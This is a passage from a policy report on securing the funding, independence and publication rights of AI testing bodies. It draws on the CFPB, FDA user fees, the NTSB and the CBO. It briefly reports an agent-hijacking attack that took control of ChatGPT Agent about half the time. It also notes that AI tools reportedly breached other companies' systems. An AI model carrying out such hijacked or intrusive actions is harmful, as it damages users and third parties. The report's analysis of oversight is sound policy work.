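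Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected this reading in December, calling it an "unsupported and transparent attempt" to deprive the bureau of funding, in an opinion quoted by Fortune (2025). Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) defends the profit reading and argues that her reading creates an unnecessary constitutional problem about appropriations. The dispute may also have been out of date, because the plaintiffs told the court that the Federal Reserve was making a profit again (Consumer Finance Monitor, *District court refuses to modify preliminary injunction against CFPB*, 2025).

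Other courts agreed with Jackson. In March 2026 Judge Edward Davila ordered the bureau to keep requesting the money it needs, and his order has no end date (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds*, 2026). A third judge ruled in September that the attempt to halt the funding was unlawful and unconstitutional (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026). An appeals court had meanwhile blocked a plan to dismiss nearly two-thirds of the bureau's staff (Berry, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, 2026).

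By late 2026 the bureau still had a legal claim to its money, but the cap was little more than half as high as before. Its future was still in dispute. In July Vought told a House panel that the bureau should not "exist in its current form" (Law360, *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*). In September House Republicans proposed putting it under annual appropriations (Heltman, 2026, *House Republicans debut CFPB reform package*). All 11 Democrats on the Senate banking committee had already backed a bill to restore and secure its funding (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). Neither plan seems likely to become law soon, because Democrats take control of Congress in January and Trump can veto their bills.

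The bureau's standing funding has helped it, because its defenders could go to court to enforce an existing law instead of winning a new vote each year. The design's main weakness is that the money depends on a request from a director whom the president can replace. An act for a testing body could instead set a sum or formula and make the transfer automatic.

### The Office of Financial Research

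The Office of Financial Research is the most similar of these bodies to the American testing centre. It is a small technical unit inside the Treasury that Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis to collect data and publish analysis of risks in the financial system. It does not regulate banks. The largest financial firms pay for it through compulsory assessments, so it needs no annual appropriation.

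The Treasury shrank the office anyway. It had 196 employees when Trump's second term began. By March 2026 it had about 100 and was preparing layoffs that would leave about 70, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026). The assessments are due to fall from $94.2 million in fiscal 2025 to $52.0 million in 2027, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. Because the firms pay these assessments, the cuts don't reduce the government's deficit. The office also budgeted about $23.5 million in 2026 for one-time costs of the downsizing, such as severance pay.

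Republicans in Congress had tried to nearly eliminate the office through the same law that lowered the consumer bureau's cap, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not qualify for the budget procedure. The Treasury achieved much of the same result without a vote. The office had also faced cuts during Trump's first term, when it laid off 40 people as part of a plan to reduce its budget by a quarter, according to Competition Policy International's *US Trump administration shrinks finance watchdog*.

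The office's founding act limited the cuts. The 2027 budget document says the office will keep its data centre and its research centre because the law requires them. But the act does not say how many people they must employ, so the Treasury could comply with a few dozen staff.

Besides losing capacity, the office may have become less open about risks. Government Executive reports that the administration has worked to limit the publication of data and written products, and one employee said officials "don't want those risks being pointed out". The Treasury did not respond to the reporter's questions. However, the office's budget document says it updated 99% of its public risk monitors in 2025.

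### Whether paying companies gain influence

Companies that help negotiate the fees they pay to a regulator can push to limit its income. In November 2025 the drug industry's representatives proposed abolishing an adjustment that raises the fees when the FDA's workload grows. They also proposed capping the yearly inflation adjustment at 1.5%, compared with 4.1% for 2025. If the FDA's costs kept rising by 4.1% a year, five years under the cap would reduce what the fees could buy by about 12%. The FDA's leaders refused to discuss either proposal in that form.

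The companies also defended the agency's public funding. When the FDA proposed to relax the minimum for public spending on drug review, they objected that Congress might then cut its contribution or the FDA might spend the money elsewhere. They have good reason to want a well-staffed FDA, because they cannot sell a new drug until the agency finishes reviewing it. AI developers can release a model without the American centre's approval, so they have much less reason to defend its budget.

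Regular bargaining may also change what an agency considers important. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* links the successive fee laws to faster reviews and a more cooperative relationship between the FDA and the industry. Cooperation can be useful, since a reviewer who answers questions early can prevent wasted trials. The best evidence of harm concerns the deadlines that came with the fees.

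In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first checked whether the deadlines affected the timing of FDA approvals, using data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and that likelihood fell sharply after the deadline. FDA decisions made before the deadlines existed showed no such peak.

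They then compared the safety records of 337 drugs approved after the fees began. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious, and 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. The comparison allowed for the disease each drug treated, its novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. The researchers suggest that rushed reviewers gave too little attention to labels and risk-management plans.

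The FDA had already disputed an earlier version of this research, published in 2008. It said it could not reproduce the numbers, and a senior official argued that the FDA approves most new drugs at or just before the deadline anyway, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted some errors and published corrected figures, which KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* summarises. In the corrected figures, severe safety problems had affected 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, compared with 14% and 3% in the original.

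The corrected gap is still large, but it is based on only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Drugs approved at the last moment may also be harder cases in ways the researchers could not measure. Faster reviews have benefits too. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs under the fee programme had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, compared with at most about 56,000 lost to drugs that companies later withdrew.

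The FDA's deadlines probably caused some rushed decisions, though the fee programme as a whole may well have done more good than harm. The evidence concerns the deadlines more than the source of funding, and Congress could have imposed the same deadlines on an FDA funded entirely by public money. But the companies wanted faster decisions in return for their fees, and AI developers would probably want the same. A testing body should therefore be wary of any levy that comes with a promise to finish testing before a model's launch date.

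### A levy for AI testing

Suppose a law gives a testing body $100 million a year and divides the bill among five developers in proportion to either the computing they use to train models or their revenue from AI. The companies and figures in this example are hypothetical.

In the first year, the five developers together use 100 units of training compute (one unit is 10^26 calculations) and earn $100 billion. Both totals grow by half in the second year, but developer A has just finished a large model and trains very little. The table shows each developer's bill in millions of dollars.

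| Developer | By compute, year 1 | By compute, year 2 | By revenue, year 1 | By revenue, year 2 | By revenue, year 1, if B leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40.0 | 6.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 54.5 |
| B | 25.0 | 33.3 | 45.0 | 40.0 | – |
| C | 20.0 | 40.0 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 27.3 |
| D | 10.0 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 14.5 |
| E | 5.0 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Bills change more under a compute levy than under a revenue levy. Under the compute levy, A's bill falls by 83% and C's doubles, while no bill under the revenue levy changes by more than $5 million. Averaging compute over two years would reduce these changes, making A's second bill $20 million instead of $6.7 million.

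A levy on training compute is arguably fairer than one on revenue, because the developers training the largest models create most of the need for testing. But the government would have to rely on companies to report their training runs, as Biden's 2023 order briefly required, and a company could avoid the levy by training abroad. Revenue appears in audited accounts, although a company that puts AI into its other products would have to estimate how much of its income comes from AI. A levy on sales within the country would stay the same if a company moved its training abroad.

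Neither base would raise much from a foreign developer that gives its models away. The American centre devotes some of its testing to Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, so American developers would be paying for tests of their competitors, though some might welcome that.

With so few developers, the departure of one large payer is a serious risk. If a developer with share *s* leaves, everyone else's bill rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). B pays 45% of the revenue levy, so its departure would raise the other four bills by 82%, whereas losing a firm that paid 1% of a levy would raise the others by only about 1%. A believable threat to leave could also give B influence, because it might persuade the other developers, and then ministers, that the levy was too high.

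A cap on yearly increases in bills would protect the remaining payers but leave a gap in the budget. With a 25% cap, the other four would pay at most $68.75 million after B left, and the body would need $31.25 million from a reserve or the government. A reserve of that size would allow one year to change the formula.

The law could instead fix the rate, for example at 0.1% of AI revenue. Developers could then predict their bills more easily, but the body would immediately lose $45 million if B left. Unlike a fixed total, a fixed rate would also give the body a financial interest in the success of the companies it tests, because its budget would grow with their sales.

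A fixed total, split among the companies that pay it in proportion to their average revenue over two or three years, therefore seems the better choice for a testing body. The act should set the total, raise it with inflation and let the body spend it without a yearly vote. As the case of the Office of Financial Research shows, the act would also have to stop the host department from collecting or spending less than the full amount.

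## Separation from regulators and the right to publish: the National Transportation Safety Board

A testing body with secure funding may still have no right to publish its findings. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has a legal duty to publish its accident reports. It is also separate from the agencies it criticises, although it was not at first.

### Eight years inside the Department of Transportation

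Congress gave the Commerce Department the job of investigating air crashes in 1926, and an aviation board took it over in 1940, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. In March 1966 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a Department of Transportation and a new safety board. Senator Warren Magnuson introduced the bill at Johnson's request, according to the Senate Government Operations Committee's *SGOC report on 1966 DOT Act* (1966).

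The National Transportation Safety Board opened in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation. Because the board was to have fewer than 300 employees, Congress thought a large department could handle its personnel and budget work more efficiently. But the same act moved the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, into the department, so the board had to decide whether another part of its own department had helped cause a crash.

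In October 1970 the FAA's two most senior officials asked the board to let the FAA rewrite crash reports before publication, according to a 1974 report by Magnuson's Senate Commerce Committee in the files of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. They disliked an unpublished report that assigned the FAA some responsibility for a 1969 mid-air collision, which had killed more than 80 people. The board refused. Its chairman, John Reed, did not tell Congress about the request, and later testified that he had not thought the matter serious.

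White House staff also pressed Reed to dismiss the board's executive director, a career civil servant and a Democrat. They wanted to give the job to a former aide to a Republican senator. The aide had no background in aviation safety. Once in charge, he tried to change the board's definition of "probable cause" and told its staff that the board was not independent.

In March 1973 a department official warned Reed that the board's Republican members could be "disciplined" over its next annual report, in which some members wanted to repeat a statement that the board's place in the department made people doubt its objectivity. Members gave differing accounts of the warning in their letters to Magnuson. One recalled a broader warning not to criticise the FAA in public, while another said Reed had not used the word "discipline" with her. Reed wrote that the official had later told him to ignore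 the threat. Several members wrote that nobody had tried to influence their crash reports.

The White House budget office thought the problem was mostly appearances. In a memo included in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15223 Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1975), it told President Gerald Ford that nobody seemed to doubt the board's independence in investigating accidents. It would have preferred to leave the board in the department. Magnuson's committee argued, in effect, that appearances were reason enough to separate the board, because the public would not trust an investigation of the FAA by a board that looked like part of the same department.

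Congress sided with the committee, and the board became a separate agency on 1 April 1975. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-633* (1975) explains that the board's conclusions may be critical of other agencies or their officials, and that no agency can do such work properly unless it is "totally separate and independent from any other department". The act also requires the board to report to Congress every year on how others have responded to its recommendations. In 1973 the administration had apparently objected to the board's plan to publish a description of the FAA's responses, so Congress made such reporting a legal duty.

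### From launch to final report

After a major crash, the board sends a "go team" to the site, led by an investigator-in-charge. The team splits into groups for subjects such as engines, flight controls, weather and air traffic control. Board staff lead each group, but many members come from outside the board through the *party system*. The investigator-in-charge invites organisations that were involved in the accident and can supply technical experts, typically the aircraft's manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union. The FAA takes part by law but does not help decide the cause.

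Parties work under the board's direction and must not release what they learn. They may not send lawyers or insurers, and victims' representatives cannot join. Because the parties see evidence as it arrives, a manufacturer can warn airlines about a faulty part long before the final report.

The board can subpoena witnesses and records, enter the site of an accident and inspect a company's files, so it does not have to rely on voluntary cooperation. These powers are in the text of the 1974 act, which is in another file at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library.

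The board usually publishes a short preliminary report, limited to facts, after about 30 days. Over the following months, the groups write detailed factual reports, which the parties check for errors. The board then opens the *public docket*, an online file of these reports, interview transcripts, photographs and test results. Outsiders can read the evidence there before the board interprets it. The parties may also propose their own conclusions, which go into the docket.

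The board's staff write the analysis without the parties. Its members then discuss the draft at a public meeting and vote on the findings, the recommendations and the *probable cause*, their best explanation of why the accident happened. Members who disagree can publish a dissent. The whole process often takes one to two years. Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the board to make each accident report public, so no official can choose to withhold it.

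### What happens to the recommendations

Nobody has to follow the board's recommendations, but the 1974 act requires the transport secretary to reply to them in writing within 90 days, with a timetable for carrying out those the department accepts and detailed reasons for refusing any others. The board announces each recommendation and reply in the government's official gazette. Companies that receive recommendations don't have to reply.

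By August 2024 the board had issued more than 15,500 recommendations and closed over 12,700 of them. Recipients had carried out 82% of the closed recommendations, or about two-thirds of all those issued if none of the open ones had yet led to action.

These figures don't show how long the changes took. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board began recommending systems that stop a train automatically. Congress didn't require them until 2008, after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020. The board may also avoid making recommendations it expects recipients to reject, and some changes would have happened without it. Even so, 82% is high for a body that can't give orders.

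The board can act quickly when a danger is immediate. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Six weeks later the board urged the FAA to keep helicopters off part of a nearby route while planes used certain runways. It also published figures showing that helicopters and planes had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in about three years. The figures embarrassed an agency of the sitting government, but the transport secretary accepted the recommendation the same day.

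Courts may not admit any part of a board report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over an accident. This keeps the board out of disputes about who should pay and gives companies less reason to hide things from investigators. Lawyers can still use much of the evidence, because the ban covers only the board's own report on the cause, which its rules distinguish from its investigators' factual reports.

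### Manufacturers inside the investigation

A manufacturer that helps investigate a crash may later have to defend itself in court over it. In a study that the board commissioned in the late 1990s, researchers at the think tank RAND warned that this conflict of interest could compromise investigations. They recommended that the board use more independent experts. Manufacturers also tend to know their aircraft better than the board's staff do, which may let them steer investigators towards particular explanations. Victims' families have no equivalent role in the investigation.

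Defenders of the system answer that nobody else has the necessary knowledge, and that the parties don't write the analysis or vote on the cause. The parties also have opposing interests. If a manufacturer blames the crew, the pilots' union will look for faults in the aircraft.

The investigation of USAir Flight 427 gives some support to both views. The plane, a Boeing 737, crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people. Boeing argued that a pilot's use of the rudder could explain the crash, while the pilots' union blamed the aircraft. After four and a half years, the board concluded that a valve had probably jammed and moved the rudder in the opposite direction to the pilots' command. Boeing's resistance may have lengthened the investigation, but it did not determine the result.

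The board can also penalise a party. In June 2024 Boeing gave journalists unpublished details about a panel that had blown out of one of its aircraft in flight. The board let Boeing remain a party but stopped giving it information from the investigation.

The parties in this system contradict each other, which is its most useful feature but one an AI testing body would find hard to copy. When a developer lends a testing body an unreleased model, there is usually no equivalent of an airline or union with its own knowledge of the product. Rival developers have the expertise, but no company would want to show them its next model. Outside researchers bound by confidentiality would probably be the best substitute.

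### The budget request that goes to Congress

When the board sends a budget request to the president or the White House budget office, it must send Congress a copy at the same time. The same rule covers its comments on legislation and its prepared testimony. No other agency may insist on reviewing any of these before Congress receives them.

Ford's budget office considered recommending a veto over this rule. It feared that if many agencies could bypass the president this way, he could no longer present a single coordinated budget. It still recommended signing because the rest of the bill was useful and Congress was putting similar rules into other laws. In the signing statement his staff prepared, Ford promised to ask Congress to repeal the rule, but it is still in the U.S. Code.

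The rule has not given the board ample funding. The NTSB (2023) said its staff had stayed at around 400 since 1997. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Asks for Funding & Personnel Increases*, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a House hearing that reports were taking longer because its aviation safety staff had fallen from 137 in 2013 to 108 when she took over. She said the board would need about 600 people and $250 million a year to work at full efficiency. The board's budget submission for fiscal 2026 presented the president's figures of $145 million and 445 staff, $3 million less than Congress had authorised.

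Congress has therefore known for years that the board wanted more money and has mostly not provided it. A similar rule would still help the American AI testing centre a little, because Congress could see how much the centre had asked for before NIST, the Commerce Department and the White House changed the figure.

### Who decides what AI testing bodies publish

The American centre has no duty to publish its evaluations. NIST's editorial reviewers check the technical quality of the agency's publications, but officials far above NIST can stop a report that passes. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who ordered the pause in the centre's reports in June 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo. Under the plan reported in October, he and another White House official would supervise three of the centre's senior staff, including people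 responsible for its reports.

The government's newer tests of hacking ability may be even less open. The official who announced them in August did not immediately explain how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

A decision in June 2026 shows why publication would be useful. The government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Fable model, a ban that the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called chaotic. The Commerce Department formally made the decision. Its AI centre seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, but the results had little influence, according to Transformer. Without a published evaluation, outsiders could not judge whether the results justified the ban. The centre was also in much the same position as the early NTSB, because an honest report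 might have embarrassed its own department.

In Britain, the institute publishes on its own website, but no act gives its directors the final say over what it publishes. Cabinet Office ministers have been responsible for it since July 2026 and could in principle block a report. British departments follow a protocol for social research, under which they should normally publish within 12 weeks of agreeing the final version. The protocol is not law and was not written for tests for hacking or biological weapons, but it shows that a government can accept a publication deadline.

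### What companies agree to

Model-access agreements may also restrict what a testing body can publish. Governments have generally announced these agreements without publishing the full terms, so it is unclear which results a company can see in advance, delay or block.

NIST lists a cooperative research and development agreement between the centre and OpenMined, a nonprofit. Under American law, an agency that signs this type of agreement must protect its partner's trade secrets and may keep some of the results confidential for up to five years. If a developer's testing agreement took the same form, a report on its model could stay secret until long after the model was obsolete.

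Testing bodies that rely on voluntary access can still publish their findings. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, each within about four weeks of the model's release. In September 2025 OpenAI said the American centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined them with agent hijacking could take control about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

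OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents also include some British findings on named models, but each company decides which findings to publish and how to describe them.

Companies can also stop sharing models altogether. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that the British institute would not get to test either company's new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. There is no public sign that either company was reacting to something the institute had published, but a testing body that relies on companies' consent has to consider, before each report, that publishing it could lead them to withhold models.

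### Results on Chinese and American models

The table shows the main published results on named models since mid-2025.

| Date | Models tested | Who published the results | How American models appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI, about the US centre's tests | As the subject |
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | US centre | Named for comparison |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | US centre | For comparison |
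| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | OpenAI and Anthropic, about the UK institute's tests | As the subject |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | US centre | Named for comparison |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Both bodies | Leading models unnamed |

In these examples, the American centre's reports assess Chinese models against American ones. When NIST published the first DeepSeek comparison, it quoted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying that "American AI dominates". The May 2026 report put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

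UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On 41 tasks that involved turning known flaws in browser software into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most successful models in earlier tests. The assessment does not name the leading American models, so readers cannot tell which ones are much better at hacking than Kimi K3.

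Ordinary reasons could explain the difference in coverage. MeriTalk reported that the Trump administration had ordered the centre to make the 2025 comparison with DeepSeek. The Chinese models' developers have no testing agreements with the centre that might restrict its reports. For the Kimi K3 assessment, evaluators ran the American models with some safeguards switched off, which normally requires the developer's help, and the developers may have asked for anonymity in return. Naming the strongest model might also help criminals choose one, although the public versions keep those safeguards on.

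These explanations don't cover everything. The Kimi K3 results came out four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the model's weights, so the two bodies had tested a version running on someone else's servers. They could test a released American model in a similar way and publish what an ordinary customer could make it do. The centre had also named American models in its GLM-5.2 report earlier the same month. Security, company wishes, instructions from officials and politics could each have played a part, and the published results don't show which did. Applying the same publication rule to every leading model, whatever its country, would give the centre less room to treat models differently for any of these reasons.

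### Publication rules for a statute

Obernolte's bill would leave publication to the centre's director. A stronger act could make publication the normal outcome and require officials to justify exceptions.

The act could start by setting a fixed deadline for publishing results, such as 30 days after a model's public release. The NTSB's one to two years would be far too slow for models that companies replace within months, and the Kimi K3 assessment appeared only a week after the model did. Counting from release would protect a company's launch plans. But developers may use a powerful model internally long before releasing it, so the act should also set a deadline for unreleased models, perhaps six months from the end of testing.

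Some findings would help attackers, such as a reliable way round a model's safeguards. The act could let the testing body put these in a classified annex and send it to the relevant committees of the legislature. Officials might use the annex to hide embarrassing findings, so the act should require the public part to include at least the model's name, the risks tested, the main conclusions and how confident the evaluators are in them. In the United States, the president has broad control over classified information, so Congress could not completely prevent an administration from classifying a conclusion. But it could require a named official to make that decision separately for each report.

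Developers should be able to correct a report but not veto it. A company could have ten working days to point out factual errors and trade secrets in a draft. The evaluators would decide what to change and publish any remaining objections with the report. The 1974 act is a useful precedent because it lets the NTSB disclose trade secrets to protect health and safety. The board must first give the company a chance to comment, unless the delay would be dangerous. Obernolte's bill would instead require the centre to get a company's consent before publishing that company's information.

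If the testing body withheld a report past the deadline, it would have to publish a notice saying who ordered the delay, on what legal ground, and when they would review the decision. Attackers might infer from the notice that a particular model was worth trying. The risk is smaller if the body tests every leading model and delays reports for many different reasons. In the most sensitive cases it could publish only totals, for example that it had completed 12 evaluations in a quarter, published nine and withheld three. Legislators with security clearance could then ask about those three.

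These rules would have made the general pause of June 2026 unlawful. Officials could still have delayed individual reports for security reasons, but the notices would have shown how often they did so, and perhaps whether most of the delayed reports were about American models. If officials had ignored the deadline, outsiders might have been able to sue, as environmental groups did when the Chemical Safety Board failed to issue a required rule.

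Congress could also keep test reports out of lawsuits for damages, as it does with the NTSB's reports, which would give developers less reason to refuse access. This would work less well for AI because the NTSB can separate the facts of a crash from its opinion about the cause, while a model's score on a hacking test is both a fact and the main finding. Keeping that score out of court could deprive people harmed by a model of their best evidence that the developer knew about the danger.

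### How a model test differs from a crash

A duty to publish AI test results would achieve little without a duty to test. The law requires the NTSB to investigate major plane crashes, and because these are public knowledge before the investigation starts, relatives and journalists will notice if no report appears. But tests of unreleased models are private. If the developer doesn't offer a model, or officials decide not to test it, the public may never learn that there could have been a report.

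The NTSB can also demand evidence, whereas most AI testing bodies need the developer's consent. Suppose a body tests ten unreleased models a year and publishes reports on two. If a new duty to publish led the developers of five of the ten models to withdraw, the body would publish five reports instead of two, but the government would lose its early warning about the withdrawn models. That would be a bad trade if officials act on private warnings, but it might be a good one if they mostly ignore them. The body could still test the withdrawn models after release, when it can pay for access like any other customer, but by then criminals could be using them too.

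The NTSB is a closer model for investigating AI accidents. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, as Rozen reported. Such breaches leave records, and a law could require developers to report the breaches and give investigators those records. Unlike in a test before release, the companies whose systems were breached would also have their own evidence and good reason to challenge the developer's account.

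## Making the legislature depend on the work: the Congressional Budget Office

Even when the law requires a report to be published, legislators can ignore it or stop funding the next one. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which projects the federal budget and estimates what proposed laws would cost, has extra protection because Congress uses its figures to decide whether a bill breaks the budget rules. CBO belongs to the legislative branch, so the president cannot appoint or dismiss its director.

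### Why Congress wanted its own figures

Until 1974 Congress dealt with taxes and spending in separate bills and had no budget of its own. It relied mostly on the president's budget office for overall totals. President Richard Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars that Congress had appropriated, much of it for sewage treatment, and argued that Congress could not control spending.

Congress responded with the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974. It restricted the president's power to withhold money, gave each chamber a Budget Committee, and created CBO to supply both committees with information. The House and Senate then disagreed for months about who should run the office. House leaders mostly wanted someone to manage the numbers discreetly, while senators wanted someone who would also analyse policy. In February 1975 the two chambers settled on the Senate's candidate,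 Alice Rivlin, an economist at the Brookings Institution.

The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, usually the majority party's longest-serving senator, appoint the director. By informal custom, the two Budget Committees take turns recommending a candidate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office*. The term lasts four years and ends on 3 January of the year before a presidential election, so it never starts with a new president. Directors may stay on until a successor arrives, and the deputy takes over if the post is empty. These rules have kept the office working through long gaps, such as the nearly two years when acting directors ran it after Rudolph Penner left in April 1987.

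The act lets either chamber remove the director by resolution, without giving a reason. This is very weak legal protection, but neither chamber has ever used the power.

The president can still have a role in choosing who leads a body in the legislative branch. For example, the president nominates the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, for a 15-year term. In November 2026 President Trump chose Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office (Rosenberg 2026, *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*). GAO has repeatedly found that the administration broke the 1974 act by withholding money, and its head can sue over such violations. Democrats called the nomination an attempt to avoid oversight.

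### From a committee's bill to the Senate floor

Suppose a Senate committee wants to create a grant for trainee nurses. While drafting the bill, its staff ask CBO for rough cost estimates of several versions. CBO keeps these estimates confidential until the proposal is public, so that legislators can change their minds in private. CBO answers thousands of such requests a year, according to its publication *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*.

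Once the full committee approves the bill, CBO has to estimate its cost, as it does for nearly every bill that reaches this stage. Its analysts start from a *baseline*, a projection of spending and revenue if current laws stay in place. The estimated cost is the difference the bill would make to that projection. The estimate accounts for changes in people's behaviour, such as extra students applying for the grant, but usually leaves out effects on the whole economy. For tax bills, CBO uses estimates from the Joint Committee on Taxation, another nonpartisan office of Congress.

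CBO sends its estimate for a bill to the sponsor and to the leading members of both parties on the relevant committees, then posts it online with an explanation. It produces 600 to 800 of these estimates a year, plus about 400 for uncontroversial bills in the House. If the estimate arrives in time, the committee must include CBO's projection in the report that accompanies its bill.

On the Senate floor, the estimate can stop the bill. Congress's yearly budget plan limits how much each committee's bills may spend. If CBO estimates that the nursing bill would cost $8 billion over ten years and the committee has only $5 billion left, any senator can raise a *point of order*, an objection that the bill breaks the rules. Setting the rule aside takes 60 of 100 votes, and without them the bill goes back to committee, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *Budget Points of Order*. Sponsors therefore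 have a strong reason to cut the cost to $5 billion during drafting, so much of CBO's influence doesn't show up in recorded votes.

These rules apply only if a member objects, and the Senate can waive them. Between 1993 and the end of 2022, senators used one rule against increasing deficits to block 49 amendments and waived it 19 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Budget Enforcement Procedures* (2003, since updated). CBO's figures are also "advisory only". The 1974 act leaves the official numbers to the Budget Committees, which normally adopt CBO's but do not have to.

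One rule does depend directly on CBO. Senators can object to any committee's bill that lacks a published CBO estimate of the costs it would impose on states, local governments and companies. A simple majority can waive the rule, but only by voting openly to go ahead without the estimate.

### How the office built its credibility

Rivlin decided early that CBO would analyse options without recommending any of them. She also hired analysts for their expertise, as the 1974 act requires, and ignored their party. Rivlin was a Democrat, but in 1977 CBO annoyed Democratic leaders by finding that President Carter's energy plan would save less oil than his administration expected. Four years later it annoyed Republicans by forecasting larger deficits than President Reagan did. After that, neither party could easily claim that the office worked for the other.

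The director appoints the staff and sets their pay without going through the executive branch's personnel office. An AI testing body with the same freedom could recruit evaluators more easily than the American centre can under federal pay scales.

CBO also publishes much of the data and some of the computer code behind its estimates. After Congress passed a large tax and spending law in 2025, CBO (2026) explained how it had analysed the law and how uncertain its estimates were. The National Taxpayers Union's *Strengthening the Congressional Budget Office Will Improve Cost Estimates* (2024) credits the two most recent directors, Keith Hall and Phillip Swagel, with making the office more transparent after complaints from the left and the right.

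CBO regularly compares its projections with what happened, and its record is mixed. A 2015 review of its revenue projections since 1982 found that they had been about 1% too high on average two years ahead and about 5% too high six years ahead, mainly because recessions are hard to predict. Positive and negative errors partly cancel out in those averages, so the error in a single year can be much larger. In May 2022, CBO projected revenue of $4.9 trillion for fiscal 2023, but the government collected $4.4 trillion.

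CBO's most famous forecasting miss was less serious than it looks. In January 2001 CBO projected budget surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion over the ten years from 2002, but the government ran deficits of about $6 trillion. CBO later traced most of the difference to laws Congress passed after the projection, including tax cuts and war funding, which its baseline is not supposed to predict. Economic surprises and technical errors accounted for a little more than a quarter.

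Estimates of new programmes can also go badly wrong. In 2010 CBO expected about 21 million people to buy health insurance through the Affordable Care Act's new marketplaces in 2016, but only about 10 million did. One reason was that fewer employers dropped their plans than CBO expected. Its economic forecasts have been about as accurate as those of the White House and private forecasters. CBO has kept its standing without being unusually accurate, probably in part because its errors have not consistently favoured one party and it publishes them itself.

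### The Clinton health plan

In 1994 CBO had to judge President Clinton's main proposal, a health insurance plan, while his fellow Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress. Clinton wanted employers to buy insurance through new regional organisations called alliances, and his administration wanted to keep the premiums out of the federal budget. Democratic leaders had appointed CBO's director, Robert Reischauer, who was also a Democrat.

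CBO concluded in February that the premiums belonged in the budget, because federal law would make people pay them. The administration had promised that the plan would reduce deficits by nearly $60 billion over six years, but CBO estimated that it would increase them by $74 billion. Both findings helped opponents, who could describe the plan as a huge government programme. The plan never reached a final vote, though the insurance industry's campaign and divisions among Democrats might well have defeated it anyway.

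Reischauer left in early 1995, after his term expired. By then Republicans had won control of Congress, and they chose his successor, so we cannot tell from this case whether Democrats would have punished him.

### The health bills of 2017

Republicans controlled Congress in 2017 and had appointed CBO's director, Keith Hall, a former official in George W. Bush's administration. That March, CBO estimated that the House bill to replace the Affordable Care Act would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years but leave 24 million more people without insurance by 2026.

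House leaders changed the bill and passed it on 4 May without waiting for a new CBO estimate. They then held it back from the Senate for several weeks so that CBO could check whether it saved enough to qualify for the budget procedure that lets a bill pass there by simple majority. On 24 May, CBO confirmed that it did and estimated that the bill would increase the number of uninsured people by 23 million. The Senate rejected the last version of its own bill in July.

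The White House attacked CBO's record, and some House Republicans proposed abolishing the 89-employee division that writes its cost estimates. The House rejected the proposal 309 to 116. Even its supporters accepted that Congress needed estimates, since they wanted CBO to collect them from think tanks instead.

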